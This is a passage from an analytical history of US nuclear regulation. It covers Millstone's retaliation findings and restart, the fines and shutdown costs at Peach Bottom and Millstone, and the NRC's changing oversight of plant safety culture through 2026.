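The company's review of its files shows that it is much harder to establish retaliation against one person than to find that an incident discouraged others. Amerine told the commissioners that staff had reviewed 228 completed cases dating back to December 1996. In 56 of them, the alleged conduct might have broken the federal rule against punishing people for raising safety concerns. The reviewers asked whether each case broke that rule and whether it had a "chilling effect," meaning that it discouraged other workers from speaking up.

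| Result for the 56 cases | Retaliation | Chilling effect |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiated | 3 | 16 |
| Unsubstantiated | 36 | 23 |
| Indeterminate | 8 | 8 |
| More information needed | 9 | 9 |

The reviewers found a chilling effect more than five times as often as retaliation. All three substantiated retaliation cases came from the valve program. Because the company was judging itself, it may have been too reluctant to find that it had broken the law, but fair reviewers could also have found such a gap.

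To prove retaliation, an investigator has to show that a manager punished someone at least partly because that person had raised a safety concern. The company can often offer another reason for what it did, as in the 1989 case at Unit 1. The investigator must then decide which explanation is true for one decision by one manager.

A chilling effect depends on what an employee's colleagues believe, and an investigator can ask them. It doesn't require a bad motive. If a manager dismisses someone for good reasons but explains the decision badly, the rest of the group may still conclude that it is safer to keep quiet.

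The effect on colleagues matters more to a regulator that relies on them to report the next fault. But a finding about the workplace does little to help someone who has lost a job. Managers may also find it unfair, because they can't refute it by showing that each dismissal was justified.

The NRC's enforcement case over the valve program took much longer than the company's response. Travers wrote in January 1999 that the case was still pending, almost a year and a half after the dismissals. He added that the staff didn't expect to issue the result until the commissioners had considered whether to end the monitoring. The NRC issued its notice of violation that year. The staff had other evidence about the workplace, but this was the most serious known case of retaliation since the order, and it would have been better to settle it before the commissioners considered ending the monitoring.

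### Objections before the vote

The commissioners held two public meetings on restarting Unit 3, on May 1 and June 2, 1998, and heard from the company, employees, residents and local officials. Kenyon told them that employees, acting on their own, had collected more than 1,500 signatures on a petition saying that management "treats us with respect," and had raised $4,000 for a full-page newspaper advertisement. This was an encouraging sign from a workforce that had recently distrusted its managers, though many who signed presumably also wanted the plant to reopen to protect their jobs.

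David Lochbaum, the nuclear safety engineer who later wrote about Peach Bottom, wanted NRC inspectors or experienced mentors at the plant around the clock during and after the restart. He believed the company had put its schedule ahead of safety. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan raised this concern with Kenyon and cited a recent example involving the system that sprays water inside the containment building after an accident.

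In December 1997 the company's internal oversight staff suspected that plates restricting the flow in the system's pipes would cause too much vibration in nearby expansion joints. The engineering department disagreed. The two groups argued for months, while oversight staff pushed for better instruments during testing and a more rigorous calculation from the supplier. Engineers eventually found that the supplier had allowed for movement in only one direction. When workers took the piping apart to move the plates, they discovered damage inside.

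John Streeter, who ran the oversight department, called this an excellent example of the department's value. Kenyon said the engineers had worked through the question with the oversight staff and had never simply dismissed it. Streeter and Kenyon had a point, because nobody seems to have punished the people who raised the problem, and the company kept investigating until it had an answer. But the company had taken months to accept a correct warning, and by then the equipment was damaged. The critics had good reason to bring this up, because Millstone had long been slow to respond to warnings.

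Kenyon denied that schedule pressure was to blame and listed occasions when the company had stopped work to check something. He said he did not object to an extra person in the control room and that the company was itself already adding staff there.

The Citizens Regulatory Commission, a group of local residents, planned to object to the rate of staff turnover. Streeter conceded that some people in his department had had four or five bosses in a year, but said that the leadership had stabilized. Kenyon thought the turnover had strengthened the organization. The group's concern was reasonable, since employees who have come to trust one manager may have to rebuild that trust with the next. Commissioner Nils Diaz said that some of the oversight staff had recently told him that management didn't always pay attention to them. He found it reassuring that they were willing to say so.

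The most awkward objection concerned a company document, Focus 98, in which managers had used the phrase "isolate cynics." At a plant with Millstone's history, employees could easily take "cynics" to mean people who raised concerns. The Citizens Awareness Network, another local group, petitioned the NRC about it. Kenyon said the company had promptly repudiated the phrase and ordered an independent investigation into its origin.

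According to *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), the commissioners asked the NRC staff for an assessment and arranged to hear it in a closed meeting on May 29. Callan recommended restart the day before that meeting, when the staff had not yet answered the petition. The NRC may have had good reasons to keep the discussion private, such as protecting individuals, but the residents couldn't see how the NRC weighed their direct question about managers' attitudes.

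### The restart of Unit 3

In May 1998 the commissioners accepted the progress on the work environment, on condition that Little Harbor stay until they decided it was no longer needed. On June 15 they left the final decision on restarting Unit 3 to Callan. The NRC staff let the restart begin on June 29, with pauses at set points so they could check the plant. Unit 3 restarted in July, more than two years after Northeast shut it down.

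The commissioners also had the results of the design review required by the August 1996 order. The engineering firm Sargent & Lundy had spent about 160,000 hours on Unit 3 and examined 15 of its 88 most important systems in detail. By late May it had found 18 departures from the approved design and 580 minor errors, none of which would have stopped a safety system from performing its function.

Sargent & Lundy could rank each fault by whether the system would still work. Little Harbor's colored grades were a reasonable way to organize its findings, but the difference between "yellow minus" and "yellow" had no measured connection to the risk of an accident.

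### Ending the outside monitoring

Kenyon told the commissioners in May 1998 that he was already comfortable without Little Harbor and saw no need for it beyond the restart of Unit 2. But Amerine reported that Little Harbor considered the achievement tenuous and thought Millstone would have a firmly established safety-conscious work environment only when it no longer needed extraordinary resources to maintain one. The company couldn't meet that standard before restart, so the NRC staff proposed to keep Little Harbor as monitor for at least six more months.

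NRC teams came back for a week in August 1998 and another in October. In August they listed eight matters to follow, including a personnel dispute within the employee concerns program itself, a coming reorganization, and who would oversee the work environment after Little Harbor left. In October they found adequate progress overall, but they couldn't reach a firm conclusion on the company's plan to move some of the program's cases to its human resources department, because the company had barely begun carrying it out. The employees' oversight panel was also being reorganized.

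Travers, who had succeeded Callan, recommended in January 1999 that the commissioners end the monitoring. Allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially over the previous four or five months, surveys were still positive, and the company had kept up its performance for seven months with little involvement from Little Harbor. This was better evidence than any the staff had before restart, because the reactor was running and the monitor had largely stepped back. It still didn't fully show how managers would behave unobserved, since NRC staff were visiting about every three weeks. Travers wrote that there was "still some fragility" in the programs and recommended further inspections.

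Northeast wanted to keep using Little Harbor for periodic assessments, which required lifting the 12-month ban on further work. Travers did not object. He wrote that the firm had been suitably independent and critical for 20 months, and that several local people wanted it to stay in some role.

These were good reasons to keep a monitor people trusted, but the ban could protect Little Harbor's independence only if the firm expected it to be enforced. Little Harbor told the NRC on November 24, 1998 that it would support a decision to end its official role, and on December 9 the company wrote that it intended to rehire the firm. Travers's account contains no sign that the prospect of work influenced Little Harbor's judgment. Even so, waiving the ban made the safeguard less credible, because the next monitor could hope for a waiver too.

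The NRC closed the order in 1999, and Unit 2 restarted the same year. Unit 1 never restarted because Northeast decided to decommission it for economic reasons.

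## Penalties, costs and the later record of both plants

The NRC set a record with its fine at Peach Bottom and broke that record with its fine at Millstone. Both fines were small compared with what the owners lost while their reactors were idle.

### What Peach Bottom cost its owner

In August 1988, eight months before the restart vote, the NRC proposed to fine Philadelphia Electric $1.25 million. The previous record was $900,000, for a temporary loss of cooling water at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, according to the Los Angeles Times. The NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 current and former operators, the first it had proposed for individual operators. Others would receive a notice of violation without a fine, according to an NRC announcement filed with Cowgill's *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List* (1987).

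Since the NRC had decided not to revoke the operators' licenses, a small fine was a sensible compromise. It held the operators personally responsible for staying awake while letting the plant keep people who knew the reactors.

Joseph Rhodes, a member of the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, wrote that one could conclude the fines had cleared the way for a quick restart. The restart wasn't quick, so his suspicion looks unfounded. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that by September the company had decided not to contest its fine, and that the plant's three other owners were liable for part of it.

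The shutdown itself cost far more. Philadelphia Electric reportedly lost $58 million because of it in 1987, according to TMI-Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, which the watchdog group compiled partly from newspapers and shareholder reports. The chronology gives conflicting totals for the whole shutdown: $300 million from a company spokesman in April 1989, about $250 million from a newspaper that October, and a company estimate of just over $214 million in December.

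The two lower figures can be reconciled. The October total included $168 million for replacement power, which the company had to buy or generate elsewhere, and $46 million in state penalties. These add up to $214 million, the lowest figure, so the October total probably includes about $36 million of other costs. The $300 million figure came without a breakdown.

### Keeping the bill from customers

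Philadelphia Electric normally passed changes in its energy costs on to customers through a yearly bill adjustment. But Pennsylvania law barred a utility from recovering the extra cost of replacement power if unreasonable or imprudent management had caused the outage. In June 1987 the state's consumer advocate asked the Public Utility Commission (PUC) to investigate the shutdown on that ground.

The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission acted before it had decided who was to blame. It calculated the next year's adjustment as if Peach Bottom's Unit 2 would run at 82.4% of capacity and Unit 3 at 50%, although both were shut, and it took out $5.85 million for replacement power in April 1987. In August it ordered hearings and told the company to keep an hourly log of its power costs. The company would have to prove that customers should pay any of the extra cost.

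By then the company had promised not to charge customers for replacement power "whose sole and proximate cause was the NRC Order." That wording mattered because Unit 2 was already down for refueling when the order arrived. The company later claimed replacement power costs for refueling and maintenance there, and the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission had to adopt tests to decide which costs the company was liable for. In August 1989 the company agreed not to charge customers for $24.3 million of its shutdown costs.

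In February 1988 the PUC also ordered the company to cut its rates by $37 million a year until Peach Bottom could restart. Over about 15 months, that cut adds up to $46 million, which is probably the source of the penalty figure.

The NRC could shut the reactors, but it could not decide who paid for the replacement power. Without the state's law, customers might have paid most of the cost of management's failure, and the company would have had less reason to fear another shutdown.

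### The co-owners and the shareholders

Philadelphia Electric owned 42% of Peach Bottom. In July 1988 the plant's other three owners, Public Service Electric and Gas, Atlantic City Electric and Delmarva Power & Light, sued the company for breaching their ownership agreement. Judge Gerry called the dispute "a clash among powerful business interests" (*Public Service Ent. Group v. Philadelphia Elec*, 1989). The company settled in April 1992 for $130,985,000, about a hundred times the NRC's fine.

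Shareholders sued Everett and Austin, the former chairman and president, on the company's behalf. Philadelphia Electric's directors voted not to oppose the suit. Under a settlement that became final in October 1990, two insurers paid about $34.5 million, of which $6.5 million went to the shareholders' lawyers and the rest to the company. If the $250 million total is right, the shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $350 million after both settlements.

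### What Millstone cost its owner

In December 1997 the NRC proposed to fine Northeast $2.1 million for more than 50 violations at Millstone. In one, sediment at the bottom of a containment building could have clogged the pumps that recirculate cooling water in an emergency, according to The Day's *Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems*. Public Utilities Fortnightly's news digest *Detroit Edison* reported that Northeast agreed to pay and said it wouldn't pass the cost on to its customers.

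The criminal case ended after Units 2 and 3 had restarted. On September 27, 1999, the company pleaded guilty to 19 violations of the Atomic Energy Act and six of the Clean Water Act, and agreed to pay $10 million in fines and other compensation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It had deliberately given the NRC false information about the qualifications of applicants for operator licenses.

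The plea agreement also put the company on three years' probation, Grist reported. The agreement required the company to donate $650,000 to a youth leadership program and $1 million for a chair in business ethics at the University of Connecticut. Michael Morris, Northeast's chief executive, told the Associated Press, "We failed to live up to what was required of us" (Providence Business News' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms*).

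The false training records raise a question about the restart, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let two reactors run again while the criminal investigation was still open. The NRC replied that its commissioners had been briefed regularly on the investigation and that the company had already corrected its operator training. That answer is reasonable as far as safety goes, but the NRC's test of reasonable assurance depends heavily on what a company reports about itself, and this company had lied about who was qualified to run its reactors.

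Repairs cost much more than the penalties. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Northeast spent over $500 million making Units 2 and 3 match their design documents, and about 300 people worked at each reactor for two years.

Replacement power probably cost even more. Time had put it at $500,000 a day for Unit 1, the smallest reactor. Units 2 and 3 were out for a combined total of almost 2,000 days, so at that rate their replacement power would have cost about $1 billion. This is a rough estimate, because power prices vary and the reactors would have spent some of that time refueling anyway.

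Northeast's shareholders also sued. Under a 1997 agreement in principle, insurers would pay the company $25 million, less lawyers' fees, and the company would change its governance (Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Northeast Utilities Settles Nuclear Management* (1997)).

Unit 1 had the worst backlog of repairs and the least power to sell. In July 1998 Northeast decided to close it after an analysis showed that running it would bring "at best, small economic benefits," according to Nuclear Engineering International. The cost of meeting the restart conditions must have counted against keeping the reactor, though the halt didn't force Northeast to close it.

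Dominion, a power company based in Virginia, agreed in August 2000 to buy the station for $1.3 billion and completed the purchase in March 2001. Connecticut's electricity deregulation law required Northeast to sell its nuclear plants regardless of its safety record, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

### Where the deterrent lay

| | Fines | Main costs of the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom | $1.25 million, plus at most $33,000 from operators | $168 million for replacement power; $46 million in state penalties; $131 million to co-owners |
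| Millstone | $2.1 million to the NRC; $10 million in criminal fines and other payments | Over $500 million for design work; roughly $1 billion for replacement power (estimated) |

The Peach Bottom fine would have covered about six days of Philadelphia Electric's replacement power at the PUC's figure for April 1987. Northeast's NRC fine would have covered about four days of replacement power for one reactor. A company that weighed these costs in advance would have worried far more about a shutdown than about a fine.

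But a large penalty deters only if the company thinks it is likely. Philadelphia Electric had received six fines in four years without losing a day of operation to an NRC order. Northeast could see what had happened at Peach Bottom and still let Millstone decline. Until the NRC lost patience, a shutdown was unlikely, while the savings from unloading fuel early at Unit 1 were certain.

The NRC also cannot adjust the cost of a halt to fit the offense, as it can with a fine, because that cost depends on the price of electricity and how long the repairs take. A regulator that knows a halt will cost hundreds of millions of dollars may put it off too long.

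### Whether managers had reason to care

In *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities* (2001), MacAvoy and Rosenthal argue that the threat of a shutdown fell on the wrong people. They write that Northeast's managers decided in the mid-1980s to make the company a low-cost producer, and cut spending on its nuclear plants. The managers largely achieved the savings they wanted, but each year of cuts made it more likely that the NRC would find the plants unsafe. The board didn't restrain the managers, who intensified the strategy even as the risk grew.

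Their explanation is that the managers gained from the cuts, while shareholders, customers and the public would bear most of the loss if the NRC closed the plants. In their book on the subject, MacAvoy and Rosenthal ask whether executives took the risk because their pay depended on containing costs. If they are right, even a billion-dollar shutdown is a weak deterrent, because the managers who take the risk don't bear most of the loss.

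The settlements fit this account, since insurers paid for the executives' alleged mismanagement in both shareholder suits. Executives could still lose their jobs, as Everett and Austin did, and in April 1999 the NRC took action against a former Northeast vice president over discrimination against employees (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Announces Enforcement Actions for Discrimination at Millstone Based on Independent Review* (1999)). But these losses are small compared with the shareholders' losses.

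Bruce Kenyon, who took over Northeast's nuclear business in 1996, blamed Millstone's decline on ineffective leaders and inefficient processes, which left jobs unfinished and staff frustrated. He rejected cost cutting as the cause, telling Nuclear Engineering International that the plant's resources "were not out of line with the rest of industry." Marty Bowling, the Virginia Power executive who led the recovery of Unit 2, also called ineffective leadership the root cause.

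Kenyon had little reason to defend his predecessors' budgets, so his denial deserves some weight. But a company can cut spending sharply and still end up near the industry average, especially if its spending was above average to begin with. Average spending may also be too little for a plant with a large backlog of repairs.

The timing is a bigger problem for MacAvoy and Rosenthal's argument. Unit 1's practice of unloading fuel too early began in 1974, about a decade before the cost-cutting strategy. By the NRC's account, the manager who didn't act on the cooling system fault in 1989 was worried about the plant's SALP scores. Cost cutting probably made Millstone worse, and it would help explain why managers didn't want to hear about expensive problems, but it can't be the whole explanation.

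### The plants after restart

The particular misconduct that shut Peach Bottom seems to have stopped. TMI-Alert was looking for faults, and in the three years after the restart it lists a sleeping guard but no sleeping control room operators. (The plant's next scandal over sleeping, in 2007, also involved guards.)

The operators may not have changed their minds. Julius Persensky, a section chief in the NRC's human factors branch, wrote that their retraining program was of limited value and that they still believed "that their previous behavior was safe." If he was right, closer supervision may have done more than the retraining.

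The company did worse at finding its own problems, the shortcoming cited when its first restart plan was rejected. In November 1991 it determined that a system for lowering Unit 3's pressure in an emergency had been inoperable from shortly after the restart in December 1989 until September 1991. Workers had installed insulation on the relief valves backwards, leaving electrical parts unprotected. The company then missed a similar fault on a Unit 2 valve until an NRC inspector pointed it out. The NRC proposed a fine for the insulation and another alleged violation (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff Fines Philadelphia Electric Company $285,000* (1992)).

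Including a $75,000 fine in 1990 over the emergency water system, Peach Bottom's fines totaled at least $360,000 in the three years after restart. The plant had been fined $485,000 in the four years before the shutdown, so the yearly rate was about the same.

The NRC's assessments of the plant improved. The SALP report that covered the shutdown called its performance "unacceptable". The September 1989 report described narrower weaknesses in engineering projects, technical assessment and support for radiation protection training. But in October 1991 Larry Doerflein, an NRC official, said there had been "little overall progress" and that the agency was still seeing the previous year's problems.

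The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found Millstone Unit 3's safety performance acceptable in the first months after its restart (*NRC Issues Performance Review for Millstone Nuclear Plant*, 1999). In 2002 the NRC fined the station $288,000 over two fuel rods missing from Unit 1's pool. The violation occurred under Northeast's ownership, so Northeast reimbursed the new owner, Dominion (2002).

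More than a decade after the sale, the NRC cited Dominion for several violations in about a year, including a failure to promptly find and fix problems with a feedwater pump. Dominion's own review found no common cause and no sign that the safety culture had eroded. Paul Choiniere, who had covered Millstone in the 1990s, wrote in The Day that the new problems were disconcerting but weren't nearly as serious as the earlier misconduct.

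### Why the record doesn't settle whether the halts worked

Violation counts are a poor measure of whether a plant has improved, because the NRC finds more violations when it inspects more closely, and it inspected both plants very closely. Capacity factors, which compare a reactor's actual output with its maximum, are also a poor measure. The average refueling outage at US reactors fell from 104 days in 1990 to 38 in 2005, so output would have risen at most plants even without an NRC shutdown.

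The NRC also halted both plants when they were at or near their worst, so they would probably have improved somewhat whatever the regulator did. Millstone then changed owners, which makes its later record even harder to credit to the halt. A fair test would compare the two plants with similar ones, under similar managers, that the NRC had left running.

The closest thing to a comparison group is the list of long outages in *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* (Lochbaum, 2006), a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Lochbaum counted 51 outages of a year or more at 41 of the 130 power reactors ever licensed in the United States. He attributed four to accidents or other damage and 11 to the replacement or repair of a major component. He called the other 36 "safety restoration" outages, in which the owner had to fix many problems that had accumulated over time. That group includes both Peach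 Bottom reactors and Millstone's Units 2 and 3. Millstone's Unit 1 is not on the list because he counted only reactors that had restarted or were still expected to.

The four outages at Peach Bottom and Millstone lasted between 2.1 and 3.2 years, which was fairly typical, since the median for all 36 outages was about 2.3 years. Apparently, satisfying the NRC about an organization takes about as long as clearing a large backlog of faults, though Millstone's owner had to do both.

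Lochbaum concluded that the usual cause was a weak program for finding and correcting problems, and that the NRC had tolerated such programs for too long. He estimated that the outages had cost nearly $82 billion in lost revenue, in 2005 dollars. That is about $600 million per reactor for each year of outage, several times what Peach Bottom's replacement power cost. His figure is higher mainly because it treats revenue as lost even when a utility buys replacement power and sells it to its customers, so his count of outages is much more useful than his estimate of their cost.

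People in the nuclear industry called the study "bogus" and "backward-looking," according to the industry blog Nuclear Notes (2006). Atomic Insights' *Discussion about the UCS report about "unlearned lessons"* disputed a claim on the Union of Concerned Scientists web page that long outages showed "no signs of stopping." Lochbaum's dates support this objection. Eight of the outages began in 1996 or 1997, and only one, at Davis-Besse in 2002, began between then and the study's publication.

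Of the 33 reactors on the list that had restarted after a safety restoration outage by 2006, only two, Davis-Besse and Sequoyah Unit 1 in Tennessee, later had another outage of a year or more. Peach Bottom and Millstone avoided a second one, but so did nearly every other plant on the list, including many that the NRC had never ordered to shut down. The list can't show what would have happened if Peach Bottom had kept running under its old managers.

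## How the US regulator stopped and resumed assessing safety culture, 1997 to 2026

When Little Harbor began work at Millstone in 1997, the NRC still used the watch list and issued graded reports, called SALP, in which it often commented on plant managers. By 2000 it had dropped both and was judging plants mainly by performance data and by the risk that individual faults posed. It began to look at safety culture again after 2002, though less directly than it had at Millstone. In 2026 the commissioners voted to cut back some of that work.

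### Why the NRC gave up SALP and the watch list

In May 1997 the GAO reported that the NRC had acted too late at three stations: Millstone, Salem in New Jersey and Cooper in Nebraska. NRC managers had discussed Millstone and Salem for three to four years before putting them on the watch list. They never listed Cooper, although its owner shut it down in 1994 over safety failures, and some of its problems dated from its first start-up 20 years earlier.

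The GAO cited a steam leak at Millstone as an example. Workers found the leak in May 1993 and tried about 30 times over 74 days to fix it while the reactor was running. They eventually made it worse and had to shut the reactor down. The NRC's senior resident inspector had recommended a shutdown, but regional managers saw no regulatory basis for one. The NRC later fined the company $237,500.

The GAO also criticized the NRC for avoiding the subject of management. The agency had taken management assessment out of its inspection guidance in the early 1990s, and individual inspection reports did not mention managers' competence. NRC officials told the GAO that competence was the company's responsibility and that the agency lacked the skills to judge it. Arthur Andersen, a consulting firm the NRC had asked to study the watch list, recommended hiring or training people who could judge it.

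The industry complained that SALP and the watch list were too subjective. Arthur Andersen's study gave this some support. It found that the criteria for listing a plant were unclear, and it identified 10 unlisted plants whose performance data closely resembled those of listed plants. Weaver later wrote in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that the NRC replaced SALP because of concerns that it was inconsistent, overly subjective and poorly focused on the most important safety issues.

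In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that set the NRC's budget, threatened to cut that budget by about a third unless the agency changed how it regulated.

The GAO wanted the NRC to judge managers sooner, while the industry wanted the NRC's decisions to depend less on judgment. The NRC mostly sided with the industry. It is hard to do both, because people usually see and hear signs of bad management well before equipment fails, and acting on those signs requires judgment.

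### Indicators and colored findings

The Reactor Oversight Process took effect in April 2000. Under it, companies report performance indicators, such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. NRC inspectors grade each fault they find by its importance to safety: Green for very low, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. The NRC uses the results to place each plant in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix. A plant in Column 1 gets only routine inspections, and the NRC does more with each column after that. Column 5 is for unacceptable performance, and the NRC would order a plant there to shut down.

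This helped the companies, because an owner could see which result had changed its plant's category and what the NRC would do next. Philadelphia Electric had no such guide when the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down in 1987.

But nothing in the new system graded management. The NRC kept three "cross-cutting areas" (human performance, finding and fixing problems, and the safety-conscious work environment) and used them to describe the causes of faults that inspectors had already found. A plant where managers punished staff for reporting problems could therefore stay in Column 1 until something went wrong that an inspector could grade.

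The NRC can still halt a plant by suspending its license, and it has a separate procedure for overseeing reactors already shut down because of serious performance problems, much as Millstone's were in Category 3.

### Davis-Besse and the changes of 2006

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to its thin stainless steel lining. The damage had built up over years, and the new process had not revealed it. NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors* describes this discovery as the reason the agency strengthened its ability to detect weak safety cultures.

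The staff offered the commissioners two direct options, a regulation on safety culture or a routine inspection of it. The commissioners rejected both in 2004, according to *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023). They told the staff to build on the cross-cutting areas instead, and not to survey plant employees. Surveys and interviews had been central to the test at Millstone six years earlier.

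Under the system that began in 2006, an inspector who writes up a fault also chooses the main weakness behind it from a list that eventually had 23 entries. For example, if a worker does maintenance without an approved work order, the inspector can link that lapse to poor control of work across the plant. Until 2015, the NRC could declare a "substantive cross-cutting issue" if four findings within a year had the same cause and it doubted that the company was dealing with the problem.

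The NRC's powers to examine a plant's safety culture itself depended on the plant's column. The table lists the thresholds that applied from the end of 2015 until 2026.

| Column | What put a plant there | What the NRC could do about safety culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results | Name the causes of findings and raise any pattern with the company |
| 2 | One or two White results in an area | Check that the company had considered safety culture as a cause |
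| 3 | Three White results or one Yellow in an area | Make its own evaluation if the company's analysis had missed a likely weakness |
| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | Review the company's assessment of its culture and carry out its own |

GAO's 2006 review *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* described the changes as the NRC's first major step toward correcting a significant weakness in its oversight.

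McKenna's review team judged in 2023 that the system worked very well for plants in Column 4. Five plants had gone through the full safety culture assessment since 2006, and none had later fallen back into Column 3 or 4. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and plants that perform unusually badly tend to improve anyway.

The team found more trouble in the columns where the NRC was supposed to act early. In 2008 two plants were in Column 3 and had declared cross-cutting issues. The inspectors accepted both companies' accounts of what was wrong with their safety cultures and decided not to do their own evaluations. Both plants were back in Column 3 by 2010. By 2011 one had reached Column 4 and the other was under the special procedure for shut-down reactors. The NRC had made a similar mistake at Millstone in the early 1990s, when it waited because it found the company's plans for improvement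 persuasive.

### Fewer warnings after 2015

In 2015 the NRC made cross-cutting issues much harder to declare, because some companies had gone through several assessments with open issues and done little about them. It raised the usual threshold for a pattern from four findings to six and required the pattern to last through three assessments in a row. Around the same time, inspectors began screening out more minor faults. The number of Green findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, leaving fewer that could form a pattern.

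*Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) reports that plants had reached the new threshold for a single named cause six times since 2015, compared with 89 times had the old threshold still applied. The NRC had declared only two cross-cutting issues, one about a work environment and a recent one about human performance.

Gavrilas, then the NRC's Executive Director, concluded that companies were correcting themselves without the NRC having to step in. Half of the 89 patterns lasted only one assessment period, which supports her conclusion. But some inspectors told her staff that the thresholds were too high, which would also produce a low count. McKenna's team had concluded that neither better performance nor better safety culture readily explained the fall in Green findings.

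### What the NRC can require

In June 2011 the NRC issued a policy statement on safety culture. It had issued related policy statements in 1989, on conduct in control rooms, and in 1996, on the freedom to raise concerns.

The NRC's 2011 policy statement describes what the agency expects of companies but doesn't require them to do it, as Lochbaum (2014) complained in *NRC and Safety Culture*. A company can't violate a policy statement, so the NRC can't fine anyone under it. Some of the NRC's other tools are much stronger than others.

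| Tool | What it requires of the company |
|---|---|
| 2011 policy statement | Nothing |
| Cross-cutting issue | No particular remedy, though the company must still correct any violations behind it |
| Extra inspection in Columns 3 and 4 | To analyze the causes of its poor results and let the NRC check the analysis |
| Rule against retaliation | Not to punish people for raising safety concerns, on pain of a fine |
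| Confirmatory order | To do whatever it agreed to in the order |
| Suspension or bar on restart | To stay shut until the NRC has reasonable assurance of safe operation |

The NRC dealt with fear of retaliation at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee without halting the plant. In a March 2016 letter, it told the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned company that runs the plant, that operators there did not feel free to raise safety concerns. The reactor already in service kept running, and the company started up a second one for the first time that May. In July 2017 the company agreed to a confirmatory order about the work environment at its nuclear plants.

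At Millstone, the NRC had made similar reforms a condition of restart. That gave Northeast a strong financial reason to satisfy the monitor, while the Tennessee Valley Authority could sell power throughout. But the NRC had found many more faults in Millstone's equipment and records, and Millstone's reactors were already idle when the NRC issued the order.

### The sleeping guards of 2007

On March 27, 2007, almost exactly 20 years after the tip about Peach Bottom's operators, the NRC received a report that armed guards at the plant were sleeping on duty. They slept in the "ready room," where guards wait to respond to intruders. According to Lochbaum, the report said that managers at both Wackenhut, the security contractor, and Exelon, which by then owned the plant, knew.

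The NRC wrote to Exelon on April 30 to ask whether the guards were attentive, and a month later Exelon answered that they were. In June a guard told the security managers that he had filmed colleagues asleep, and they told him to stop filming. NRC inspectors checked on August 22 and found the guards attentive. On September 10 a New York television station, WCBS, broadcast the videos, including one from August 10. The guard was suspended a week later over "trustworthiness concerns."

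The Project on Government Oversight (POGO) sent the NRC's chairman a copy of a letter that a former employee had written to the plant's resident inspector that March. According to the letter, guards were too afraid of retaliation to report the problem. POGO saw no sign that the NRC had followed it up. If this was the tip that Lochbaum describes, the NRC did follow it up, but mainly by asking the accused company. By contrast, in 1987 the NRC had put its own inspectors in the control room within a day.

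Exelon dismissed Wackenhut that September. The NRC's investigators concluded that the plant had been adequately protected throughout, though they criticized the guards' supervisors. In February 2008 the NRC gave Exelon a White finding. It did not fine the company or the guards, or order either reactor to shut down.

Lochbaum argued that both cases involved the same problem, a sustained practice of sleeping on duty that managers tolerated. If so, he wrote, the NRC had either overreacted in 1987 or underreacted in 2007, and he clearly thought it had underreacted.

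Two differences between the cases could justify keeping the reactors running in 2007. An operator asleep at the controls may miss the start of an accident, while guards in a ready room act only when colleagues watching the cameras and sensors call them. Exelon also got rid of the responsible contractor within weeks of the broadcast, whereas Philadelphia Electric had ignored years of warnings about its own managers.

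But Lochbaum is right that the NRC drew very different conclusions from similar behavior by managers. In 1987 Stello took the sleeping as evidence of what to expect from the company in general. By 2007 inspectors were grading each lapse by its own importance to safety, so the same inference had much less influence on what the NRC did next. A company that told the NRC its guards were attentive while they were sleeping gave the agency reason to doubt its other assurances, even if their sleeping added little danger.

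### Whether surveys can measure safety culture

The NRC needs a way to measure safety culture if it wants to act on a poor one before something breaks. The best evidence on this from US reactors is *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), by two NRC researchers and one from INPO. The study used a survey that INPO ran in the summer of 2010 at 63 sites, or 97% of the country's nuclear plants.

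INPO invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, including long-term contractors, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. They used a seven-point scale to rate statements about, for example, whether safety took priority over production. The researchers kept 60 of the 110 statements and grouped them into nine factors, including management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns and a questioning attitude. They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

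Sites with better scores generally performed better. The correlation between the overall score and unplanned reactor shutdowns was −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. The two measures therefore shared about 14% of their variation in the first year and 7% in the second, which are the squares of the correlations. Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant and in the expected direction. Chance alone would produce about one, but the measures overlap, so the 13 results aren't independent.

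The study also bears on a question raised at Millstone, whether many allegations to the NRC are a bad sign. Across the industry, they seem to go with a weaker safety culture, though a high count at any one plant is still ambiguous. Sites that scored lower on questioning attitude tended to have more allegations that year (a correlation of −0.41) and the next (−0.48). The average site had about six allegations in 2010, far below Millstone's 42 a year in the 1990s.

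Answers on one factor, personal responsibility for safety, barely distinguished one site from another because nearly everyone agreed that it was their job to raise concerns. Little Harbor had the same difficulty at Millstone when it asked workers whether they would report a serious problem.

Morrow and colleagues were careful not to claim that a poor culture caused poor performance, because they had surveyed each site only once. Poor performance could instead harm the culture, since people at a plant that keeps breaking down may lose faith in their managers. Several performance measures were also counts of NRC findings or causes named by inspectors, who may have been reacting to the same atmosphere as the workers. This is less of a problem for the figures on unplanned shutdowns. One of the two missing sites had asked not to take part because it was preparing for a review of its organization,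 and it might well have scored unusually high or low.

The biggest limitation for a regulator is that nobody has established what score counts as healthy. The average was 5.61 out of 7. A score well below that might justify sending inspectors, but it would be weak grounds for stopping a reactor because so much of the variation is unexplained.

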